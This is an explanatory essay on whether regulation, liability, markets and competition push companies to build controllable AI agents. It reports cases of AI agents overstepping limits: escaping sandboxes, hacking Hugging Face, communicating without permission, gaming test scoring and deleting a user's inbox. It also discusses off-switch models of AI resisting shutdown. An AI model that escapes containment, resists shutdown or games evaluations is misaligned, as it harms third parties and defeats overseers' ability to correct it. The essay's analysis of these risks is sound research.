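# Regulation, public pressure and the incentive to build controllable AI

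## What is a controllable AI system, and who decides how controllable it is?

An AI system is controllable to the extent that people can see what it is doing, limit what it can reach, correct it when it goes wrong and stop it. Controllable design means building a system so that people can do all four. This usually has drawbacks, because checks slow a system down, restrictions remove some of its uses, and companies must pay engineers to build both. Every company that sells AI therefore has to decide how much control to build in. Researchers disagree about what companies will choose without outside pressure, and about whether laws, lawsuits, insurers, customers and voters can push them towards better choices.

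The spread of AI agents has made this a practical question. A person decides whether to use the text a chatbot produces, but an agent, usually a language model with access to other software, can send emails, edit files and pay bills on its own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a synthesis with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes agents as a rapidly growing source of risk and cites doubts about their reliability as a reason organisations hold back from using them.

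### What control consists of, and what it costs

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, sets two conditions for controllability. The system must show its state to a controller (a person or another outside agent) well enough for the controller to act on it, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. ISO/IEC call an unsafe system that can no longer receive or execute such instructions "out of control". An unsafe system can end up in this state just because its connection drops.

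Suppose a building-supplies firm gives an AI agent access to its email and bank account, and asks it to deal with suppliers' invoices. The agent's developer, and to some extent the firm, now has several choices to make.

One design choice is how often the agent must ask permission. If it asks before every payment, a clerk who has to click through sixty requests a day loses much of the time the agent was supposed to save, and may well stop reading them after a week or two. In *Trustworthy agents*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concedes that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts, a problem engineers call approval fatigue. Usage figures in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* are consistent with this. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions,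 and experienced users give it even more freedom. Casper and Mindermann add that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some of the oversight has changed form rather than disappeared. Anthropic's own remedy is to have the agent present a whole plan for approval before it starts, with the user free to step in later. This takes much less of the user's time, but a plan the clerk approved at nine o'clock may not cover an invoice that arrives at ten with new bank details.

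Permissions are another choice. The agent could have access to the whole mailbox and the power to pay anyone, or it could read only the invoices folder and pay only suppliers on a list, up to $2,000 at a time. Security engineers call the narrow version least privilege, which means giving a program the minimum access that its current task requires. With these limits, the agent can't pay a fake invoice from an invented supplier, but it also can't pay a real invoice from a new supplier until somebody adds the name to the list. The added control makes the agent less capable. Setting narrow permissions also takes work that people are tempted to skip. Huawei's cloud business, in guidance that Casper and Mindermann quote, tells customers "not to grant permissions with a single click to save time".

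Controlling an AI system also depends on having a record of what it did and why. A log can show that the agent paid $1,900 to a roofing company on Tuesday, and readable reasoning, the notes a model writes while it works through a task, may show why. Both take effort to build and protect, since logs containing account numbers attract thieves. The notes are also imperfect evidence, as Casper and Mindermann cite research by Anthropic which found that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer. If a developer found that a model worked faster with notes no human could follow, the developer would have to choose between speed and readable reasoning.

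The last choice is how to stop the agent. If the clerk halts it halfway through a batch of forty payments, some of the money has gone and the accounts may be half updated, so stopping it mid-task takes more than an off button. Casper and Mindermann describe a "containment ladder" from IBM, which first slows the agent's use of its tools, then cuts it off from sensitive resources, and only in critical cases shuts it down permanently. They also describe a proposal from Google Cloud to bundle an agent's actions so that an operator can reverse each bundle as a unit. But nobody can unsend an email, and a bank transfer may be nearly as hard to reverse. A firm that wants to be able to undo payments would have to hold each one for an hour or so before releasing it, and suppliers would dislike the delay.

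The cost of control is the money, time, speed or capability a developer gives up to make a system more controllable. Developers bear much of it early. Casper and Mindermann note that basic decisions about architecture become hard to change, and that the chance to add meaningful controls can shrink considerably once an agent is in use.

### Control, alignment and misuse

Casper and Mindermann define control as monitoring an AI system after its creation and intervening where necessary. This differs from alignment, the effort to give a system the goals and behaviour that its makers intend. An invoice agent is aligned if it tries to pay the right people, and controllable if a clerk can intervene when it pays the wrong ones, whatever the reason. A developer can achieve either without the other. A well-aligned agent that nobody can stop works well until its first serious mistake, and a badly aligned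 one may do little damage if its permissions are tight.

The two depend on each other. Casper and Mindermann's safeguards for agents address systems that malfunction or that outsiders have hijacked or misused. They say explicitly that the safeguards do not address an agent that works exactly as its engineers built it and effectively pursues the wrong goal.

Misuse is a different problem because the fault lies with a person. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review with government backing, puts malicious use and malfunctions in separate categories, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. If a dishonest manager orders the invoice agent to pay the manager's own account and the agent obeys, the agent is perfectly controlled, but by the wrong person. Controllable design helps against misuse only if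 it also determines whose instructions the system follows.

### Why the stop is the hard part

Even a simple malfunction can prevent a stop command from working. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting her inbox. In *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Ahmed (2026) quotes Yue as saying that she could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said that the agent had lost her instruction during "context compaction", when the software condenses a long working record to save space. She had tried the same setup on a small test inbox, where the record presumably never grew long enough for this to happen.

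The agent's restraint existed only as a sentence in its own notes, which went missing, and nothing in this case suggests that the agent was protecting itself. A permission setting that barred deletion would have remained in place. This is why Casper and Mindermann want developers to build the stop outside the agent's reasoning, where the surrounding system controls it and the agent cannot alter it.

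More capable agents are harder to control, and people have worried about this since the early days of computers. In a 1951 radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Alan Turing imagined machines more intelligent than people. He conceded that we might keep them subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but said that even then we should feel greatly humbled as a species. His earlier point that people can give a machine orders without knowing what the consequences will be is more relevant here.

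The computer scientist Stuart Russell built the modern argument on that gap. His 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, starts from a machine that pursues a fixed objective. Such a machine picks the actions that make success more likely, and it cannot succeed once somebody has turned it off. So for almost any objective, preventing a shutdown is a useful step, and a machine capable enough to foresee the shutdown has reason to prevent it. If someone tells the invoice agent to clear every invoice by Friday, a clerk who might halt it on Wednesday becomes an obstacle. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has objected that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless engineers build one in. Russell replies that his argument doesn't require such an instinct, because the machine would preserve itself only as a means to its objective.

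The argument does depend on the machine's objective being fixed, and on its having both the foresight to anticipate the switch and some way to reach it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, changed the assumption about the objective and worked out what follows. In their model a robot considers an action whose value to a human is U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over U. It can act at once, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields zero. Or it can announce the action and wait, which leaves the human free to allow it or to press the switch. The robot's incentive to wait is the expected value of waiting minus the better of the two alternatives:

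Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows the action. If the human always allows good actions and blocks bad ones, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

For example, suppose the invoice agent thinks a bill is 80 percent likely to be genuine and otherwise fraudulent. Paying a genuine bill is worth 10 to the firm, and paying a fraudulent one costs it 30. Paying at once has an expected value of 8 − 6 = 2. Waiting for a clerk who catches every fraud and passes every genuine bill has an expected value of 8, so Δ is 6 and the agent does better by leaving the switch alone. If the clerk sometimes makes the wrong call, waiting is still better as long as the error rate is below about 43 percent. If the agent is 98 percent confident that the bill is genuine, the error rate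 has to be below about 6 percent. If the agent is completely certain, any chance of a wrong call makes it better to bypass the clerk.

In this model a machine defers because it is unsure what people want and expects them to know better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this, pointing out that a self-driving car carrying an unaccompanied toddler should not offer the toddler an off switch. A later paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), extended the result to any pattern of belief and human error and showed that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics. Neither paper shows how to build the right amount of doubt into a commercial product. The incentives also seem to work against it, since confidence reduces the machine's reason to defer in the model, and customers pay for agents that are confident and need little help.

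Some real agents have already broken through controls in pursuit of a goal. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. The agents defeated a limit on access rather than an off switch, but the pattern is close to the one Russell described, since breaking out was a step towards another goal.

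### Who sets the level of control

Engineers make the first decisions, often as defaults that nobody revisits. Their managers set the budget and the launch date, and can hold a product back until the shutdown mechanism works. Russell and the psychologist Steven Pinker disagree about whether engineers would insist on that unprompted. The business that uses the agent then chooses its own settings, and the cloud company that runs the software chooses others. Casper and Mindermann assign separate duties: the agent's developer builds the means of shutdown, the business decides what should trigger it, and whoever runs the surrounding system reverses the damage. They conclude that no one party controls the whole arrangement, which also lets each party blame the others.

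People outside these companies also have influence, mostly through money. Customers can refuse to buy, or write a requirement into the contract. Insurers can charge more for an agent with broad permissions, or decline to cover it, but Casper and Mindermann describe the methods for pricing agent failures as being at an early stage. Courts can impose liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Lawmakers can require controls, as the EU's AI Act will for systems it classes as high-risk. Voters choose the lawmakers, and if they complain loudly enough, they can sometimes get a company to change before a law requires it.

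The case for outside influence rests largely on external harm, the part of the damage from an accident that falls on people other than the developer and its customers. If the invoice agent empties the firm's account, the firm will complain and perhaps change supplier, so the developer has a reason to care. If the agent instead emails a plumber's bank details to a criminal, the harm falls on someone who never chose the agent or had any say in its design. Suppose a better safeguard would cost $100,000 and prevent $60,000 of expected losses to customers and $300,000 to everybody else. A developer and customers who consider only their own losses will leave it out, although it would save $260,000 more than it costs. Casper and Mindermann warn that an agent can satisfy all of their principles and still pass risks on to people who had nothing to do with it, and they say this needs more research.

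### Three kinds of rule

When lawmakers do step in, they can regulate a product in quite different ways, and ordinary household goods show how.

A design rule requires a particular feature. In the United States, for example, a walk-behind power mower must have a control that stops the blade when the user lets go. An inspector can check for the control in a minute, but the maker has to include it even if somebody invents something better.

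A performance rule sets a test that a product must pass and lets the manufacturer decide how to pass it. American rules for child-resistant medicine packaging, for example, require manufacturers to try the package on a panel of young children, at least 85 percent of whom must fail to open it within five minutes. Such a rule works only if the test resembles what happens at home.

A disclosure rule only requires companies to provide information. A cereal maker, for example, must list the sugar content on the box but may add as much sugar as it likes. The rule is cheap to follow, but it has little effect unless shoppers read the label and buy something else.

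For the invoice agent, a design rule might require a stop control that the agent cannot access. A performance rule might require the agent to halt within two seconds in 99 of 100 trials, including trials where halting means missing its deadline. Under a disclosure rule, the developer could sell an agent that failed half of those trials, as long as it published the result. Lawmakers can also combine these types of rule. The mower standard, for example, requires the control and also requires the blade to stop within three seconds.

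## Would engineers build controllable AI without being made to?

Lawmakers would need few of these rules if developers built controllable systems voluntarily, and several prominent researchers expect that they mostly will. They argue that engineers made cars, factories and jets far less deadly, and that no company wants to sell a product that misbehaves. Critics answer that governments forced many of those improvements, and that AI may fail in ways that give engineers no chance to fix the problem and try again.

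### The case for ordinary engineering

In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker treats AI as a technology like any other, which engineers develop in steps, test before use and keep adjusting for safety. He finds the usual disaster story self-refuting because it requires people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine yet foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. It also requires a machine brilliant enough to rewire human brains yet unable to work out what somebody meant by a request. Pinker considers the ability to balance conflicting goals part of intelligence, "not an add-on to intelligence that engineers might forget to install".

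Pinker's evidence is that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent, and often by 99 percent, since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. He attributes this to a "culture of safety" that developed as societies came to value human life more highly. He thinks it absurd to suppose that the same societies will suddenly give untested machines control of the physical world.

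Yann LeCun, the AI researcher who doubts that machines will want to preserve themselves, has said that worrying about the safety of superhuman AI today is like worrying about turbojets in 1920, before anybody had a design to make safe. Engineers later made jets reliable by repeated refinement, and he expects AI to develop the same way, with mistakes that hurt some people but don't wipe out humanity. In Seoul in October 2026, he again compared AI to jets, saying that with proper safety standards AI is safer to develop than a jet, the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He added that AI advances gradually and in many separate fields, so no superhuman system can suddenly appear and take over.

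However, LeCun conceded at the same event that attackers can talk today's language models past their restrictions, and that fine-tuning (further training to adjust a model's behaviour) can hardly constrain them fully on its own, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026), a Chinese report. His optimism rests on a different design, the "world model", which his company AMI Labs is developing. A world model predicts how an action would change the system's surroundings, so the system could check a plan against its safety limits before acting on it. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, quotes him asking how anyone could ensure that a system acts safely if it can't predict the consequences of its own actions. LeCun admits that this will not be simple to build, but says engineering can solve the problem. Even if he is right, his argument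 gives little reassurance about the language-model agents that companies are selling in the meantime.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add a commercial argument in a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay that describes AI as "normal technology". They predict that poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense". Companies give a system important work only after it has done well at minor work. Their example is a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owner will switch it off and the engineers will redesign it, long before anybody trusts it with a factory. Similarly, a firm that catches the invoice agent paying the wrong suppliers would probably look for another product, which gives a developer with better permission settings a chance to win the business.

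Narayanan and Kapoor also think engineers already have most of the tools they need. Monitoring can call in a person when something looks wrong, and circuit breakers can halt a system that crosses a threshold. Neither requires a person to approve every action, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect would lead to rubber-stamping or to losing out to a less safe competitor.

### How much of the record belongs to engineers?

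Pinker writes that "governments and engineers" used accident statistics to introduce "countless regulations, devices, and design changes". The 95 percent fall in his accident figures is therefore the combined result of law and engineering, and does not show what engineers achieve on their own. He does not separate the two effects, and he had no need to, because he was arguing that institutions of every kind, including laws, keep technology in check. That is a reasonable argument against expecting catastrophe, but it does not support the further claim that AI developers will do well without regulation.

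LeCun said in Seoul that AI is safer than jets if it has proper safety standards. The remark has a similar gap, because somebody has to write those standards and make companies follow them. Aircraft makers answer to government certifiers, who can stop a plane from flying.

Driverless cars look like a better test, because the industry is recent and firms took different approaches to safety. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four of them. Waymo expanded cautiously and had the best safety results. Cruise expanded faster, had worse results and was about to close when they wrote. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and Uber had to sell it. Tesla had also been aggressive, and critics often accused it of using its customers as testers. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that safety helped cause commercial success.

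Their own account gives regulators a large part in that outcome. Cruise lost its licence, which they call "a big part of the reason" that it fell behind Waymo. They describe the role of regulation as small but helpful, yet they also say that every company faced the threat of losing its licence. Such a threat can change behaviour even if it is never carried out, so "small" may be an underestimate. They leave open how much Tesla's attitude to safety will hurt it. Since the outcome for one of the four companies is undecided and a regulator held another back, the example suggests that safety benefits companies where an authority can take the worst performers off the road.

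Narayanan and Kapoor would accept much of this. They want regulation to fill the gaps that markets leave, and they say that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common in the history of industry. But they reject drastic intervention based on the assumption that AI will become impossible to control.

Their essay also contains some awkward evidence that a company can test a product in good faith before use and still leave out the conditions that matter. Epic, a medical software company, built a tool to predict sepsis that appeared highly accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away the answer during testing but was no help with a patient whom nobody had yet diagnosed. The makers of the early Bing chatbot evidently didn't foresee that conversations would run past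 a few turns, and the chatbot behaved erratically in longer ones.

### Russell's replies to Pinker

Russell and Pinker disagree about what a safety culture is. For Russell, it is just people spotting what might go wrong and working out how to prevent it. People who warn about AI are therefore doing part of the work that produced Pinker's statistics, so it makes little sense to cite those statistics as a reason to ignore the warnings. This argument is slightly unfair to Pinker, whose main complaint is that people who predict disaster ignore the safeguards societies already have. But it is a good reply to anyone who thinks technologies become safe on their own as they mature.

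Russell also points out that our advanced safety culture still produced Chernobyl, Fukushima and runaway global warming. Pinker could answer that, in the case of Chernobyl, the Soviet Union suppressed the open feedback that he thinks keeps technology safe. Fukushima is harder to explain that way, because Japan is a rich democracy with excellent engineers. Global warming is harder still, and it may be the closest of the three to the problem of external harm, because the people who burn the fuel bear only a small part of the damage.

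Russell's most important reply is that the basic design is at fault, whereas Pinker imagines engineers removing faults one by one from a basically sound machine. The design, which Russell calls the standard model, is a machine with a fixed objective. Nobody can write down everything that people care about, so the objective will be incomplete, and a more capable machine will do more damage in pursuing it. Ordinary engineering progress under this model therefore makes the problem worse. A clever machine would understand what people really wanted, but Russell argues that it might still knowingly cause them problems, because nothing in its objective made those problems count.

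It is debatable how well this describes current AI. Language models learn first from human writing, and later training rewards them for many different things, so they don't have a single written objective like Russell's imagined machine. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that training a system to maximise a single score over a long period is notorious for going wrong, but they expect such agents to be more ineffective than dangerous in the open-ended conditions of the real world. Pinker added in 2019, accurately at the time, that no AI program had "made a move toward taking over the lab".

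### Evidence from 2026

#### Fewer misbehaving agents at Anthropic

Developers often run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something helpful just outside it. Recent Claude models still reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but they behave badly there far less often than earlier models did. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) similarly reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November, was better at finding security flaws but less inclined to escape its sandbox in controlled tests, although no law required this improvement.

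Simple measures applied when the model is used, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model or giving it a way to report a hole, cut reaching outside the sandbox by up to 96 percent. A company will probably adopt a safeguard without being forced to if it takes only a paragraph of instructions.

These scenarios are deliberately tempting, so the results are weak evidence of how models behave in everyday use. Suppose one task in a thousand offered a similar temptation and customers ran a million tasks a day. A model that misbehaved in only 3 percent of the tempting cases would still do so 30 times a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the agents have access to.

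There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company has hardly estimated how much a model's behavior changes when it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic also reported, in the system card for an earlier version, Mythos 5.1, that an outside partner had seen the model exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files beyond its environment. The company rated the incident low in severity.

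Anthropic also made these improvements under outside scrutiny. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested an earlier model, Mythos 5, on a hacking exercise with internet access switched on and the usual safeguards against cyber misuse switched off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its account on 4 August, three months before Mythos 5.2 came out. The drop in misbehaviour from older models to newer ones is good evidence that engineers can change this behaviour when they try, but weaker evidence about how hard they would have tried without that scrutiny.

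#### The break-in at Hugging Face

The strongest evidence against the optimists is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files without permission, and that roughly 700 took part in the attack over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, which is close to what Pinker said no program had attempted. Their goal still seemed to be the test rather than domination.

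In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun called the recent incidents "totally preventable" and blamed poor human oversight and sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". OpenAI's own findings mostly support him. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test lacked the safeguards used in its commercial products. In a later evaluation, giving the models the public product's instructions and surrounding software could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning but was not running it on these tests. The version in use by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

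So known engineering could probably have prevented the incident. But the optimists' argument also depends on developers applying what they know without outside pressure, and OpenAI had left safeguards it had already built turned off while a highly capable unreleased model attempted hacking tasks. One likely reason is that customers see the safeguards on products but not on internal tests. Part of the damage also fell on another company, which had no say in how OpenAI ran the test. LeCun himself told Forlini that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity, which, if true, is an argument for outside pressure to make them learn it.

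OpenAI had several chances to step in. An internal team noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team repaired the affected service and testing resumed, but the people in charge of the repair hadn't understood what the agents were doing, and within days the agents were doing it again. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July, about a week after the break-in, that its own agents were responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the delay to inadequate monitoring.

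The causes also give some support to Russell. During one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken, and Axios reports that some were rewarded for results they had reached in unintended ways. The test that followed included tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Many agents kept going for days after they had the answer because they wrongly believed that the scoring demanded more. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He meant this as reassurance, but Russell could have said the same thing as a warning. On the other hand, some agents saw what the others were doing, judged it unethical and refused to join in, so training had evidently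 given them more than one objective.

OpenAI's response is again evidence for the optimists. It paused part of the training of its latest models, kept its largest planned run on hold and moved staff to security and alignment work, "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. No rule had specified these measures. But OpenAI was also in serious trouble. Axios reports that by late August Alabama's attorney general had sent it a subpoena and other states had asked it to preserve documents.

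Bad luck or carelessness at one company doesn't fully explain such incidents. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Many of these happened in tests, which is a particular problem for Pinker's argument, because testing before use protects the public only if the test itself can't hurt anyone.

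### Will failures be small, visible and repairable?

Both sides agree that AI will fail sometimes. Pinker's accident statistics and LeCun's turbojet example both describe a process in which people notice a failure and engineers fix its cause before the next one. The two sides disagree mostly about whether people will continue to be able to notice and fix AI failures this way.

The optimists expect failures to stay small because companies will extend trust to AI gradually. The results of the Hugging Face incident fit that expectation. OpenAI says that its customers' data and products were unaffected, and the agents took only limited private data. But hundreds of agents took part, which has no real equivalent in a car crash. Copies of one model share the same faults, so a mistake can happen in thousands of places at about the same time. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a misbehaving agent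 in control of almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic loss of data. They treat this as a reason to prevent any one company from becoming that powerful, a sensible aim, but one that engineers cannot achieve by themselves.

The comparison with transport is weakest on visibility. When a car crashes, people know that it crashed and usually who made it, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the recommendation systems have caused, and where they think companies have arguably neglected safety. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media. An invoice agent that empties an account fails as visibly as a car that crashes, but if it leaks a plumber's bank details, the leak may never be discovered, and then neither the market nor the engineers will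 respond. Even at OpenAI, which had logs, alerts and its own security staff, nobody understood the warning signs for weeks. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious, or at least check the findings.

Repair is the hardest of the three to judge. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that an AI is seriously dangerous only if it has a bad goal, the ability to pursue it and surroundings that let it act. Fixing a sandbox changes only the surroundings. Bengio said at a United Nations meeting in September that if capabilities keep growing and nobody solves alignment, it is "almost certain" that some AI will be smart enough to get through our defences (*Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum*, 2026). It might persuade a person rather than beat the security software. LeCun expects defenders to gain the advantage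 over time, since they usually have more resources and can share what they learn. Anthropic's results modestly support his view, because Mythos 5.2 was less inclined to escape in tests although it was better at finding security flaws. OpenAI's failed repair in early July supports Bengio's.

Learning from failures also requires the ability to stop using what failed. An airline that discovers a fault in its jets can ground them until engineers fix it. Nobody can do the same with an AI system whose stop control has failed, or with one that works to keep itself running in the way Russell describes. Developers can improve most features of a product after seeing what breaks, but if they wait to see whether the stop control works, they may be unable to withdraw a version in which it fails.

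## Why might competing companies build in less control than they want?

A developer that understands all this may still leave controls out because it has to consider what its rivals will do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Companies can also use pressure from rivals as a convenient excuse, so it helps to work out when it would actually change their choices.

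### Two firms and a safeguard

The numbers in this example are invented, and amounts are in millions of dollars. Firms A and B sell competing invoice agents and share a market worth 100. Good controls, such as narrow permissions and a stop that the agent can't alter, cost each firm 10. If only one firm leaves them out, its agent is faster and needs less attention, and that firm takes 65 of the market. But a firm that leaves them out also has a 10 percent chance of an accident that costs 1,000. The firm would bear 150 of that and outsiders 850, so the firm's expected loss is 15 and the outsiders' is 85.

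| | B builds controls | B skips them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A builds controls | A 40, B 40 | A 25, B 50 |
| A skips them | A 50, B 25 | A 35, B 35 |

If firm A expects firm B to build controls, A can earn 40 by building them too or 50 by skipping them. If A expects B to skip them, A earns 25 with controls and 35 without. A earns 10 more by skipping in both cases, and B faces the same choice. So both firms skip controls and earn 35 each, although both would prefer the 40 they would each earn if both built them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. When both firms skip controls, outsiders have an expected loss of 170.

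Competition causes this result. A single firm that owned the whole market would pay 10 for controls to avoid an expected loss of 15. The result also depends on the firms having enough at stake. If each bore only 50 of the cost of an accident, its expected loss would be 5, and both would prefer to have no controls. Accidents would still harm outsiders, but the companies would be building as much control as they wanted.

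Skipping the controls is worth an extra 10 to a company whatever its rival does, so an expected penalty above 10 makes building them the better choice. If a regulator catches one breach in five, the fine has to be more than 50.

Liability for all the harm would raise the expected cost of skipping from 15 to 100, but it deters a firm only if the firm can pay enough in damages. Skipping saves the firm 10 and brings in 15 in sales, so the expected damages must exceed 25. With a 10 percent chance of an accident, the firm must be able to pay more than 250. A poorer firm would still profit from skipping.

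Buyers can also change the outcome. If enough of them prefer the safer agent to keep the market share of the only firm skipping controls below 55, that firm earns less than 40 and would do better with controls. The careful firm then keeps more than 45 of the market, so it no longer has to skip controls to protect itself.

### What makes cooperation likely

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote when all three worked at OpenAI, treats safety as a collective action problem. They ask why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, don't all cut corners on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces make drug companies bear more of the cost of failures. They considered these pressures weaker for AI, partly because customers can't easily judge how safe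 a complex system is and partly because little regulation was aimed at AI at the time.

According to Askell and colleagues, companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another, gain a lot if everyone cooperates, lose a lot if nobody does, lose little by cooperating alone, and gain little by cheating. A and B do poorly on most of these conditions. Each gets only 5 from cooperating, but gets 10 from cheating on a careful rival and loses 10 if it is careful alone. Two of the remedies that Askell and colleagues propose, joint safety research and outside oversight, could improve these payoffs. They also stress that companies can cooperate on safety and still compete on everything else.

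### Models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race, in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each losing team, where e stands for enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

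Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at

s = µ/(en)

with full safety if this comes to 1 or more. With µ = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams each choose s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If enmity falls by half, two teams take full precautions and the risk disappears.

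If the two teams know exactly how capable they both are, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to about 67 percent, because a leader with a close rival cuts back on safety to stay ahead.

The model assumes that the race has one finish line and one winner, and that each team chooses its level of safety once. Askell and colleagues point out that AI companies may instead be in a perpetual race to stay ahead, and that later entrants sometimes do better by learning from the leader. Companies have little reason to cut corners on safety if being first is worth little.

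Newer models keep the conflict between speed and safety but let firms make more realistic choices. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between the two while racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, more competitors lead each firm to put a larger share into speed. If the market is large enough, firms keep racing even when reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether it took part or not, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (UChicago Harris, 2026). Limiting firms' resources could also reduce safety, because in some markets with few competitors, better-funded firms can put more into both safety and speed.

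In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without any law or agreement. Each firm can set its speed anywhere from 0 to 1 and change it at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. Once the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the level of safety, the firms risk a disaster that ends both their profits. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on λ, a measure of the risk the firms face if they race from the point where capability and safety are equal.

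If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace. If λ is above (1 − g)α, a safe pace is stable but an all-out race is not. Between these two values, both a safe pace and an all-out race are stable. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the boundaries are λ = 0.5 and λ = 1.

At a risk of 0.9, then, each firm will slow down if it expects the other to, and race if it expects the other to race. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396, about 1.5 percent less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing too. That small difference is enough to keep the race going. Firms in this position are better off than A and B, because once each is confident that the other will slow down, neither has a reason to race. At low risk, such confidence doesn't help, because a firm does better by racing even if its rival has slowed down.

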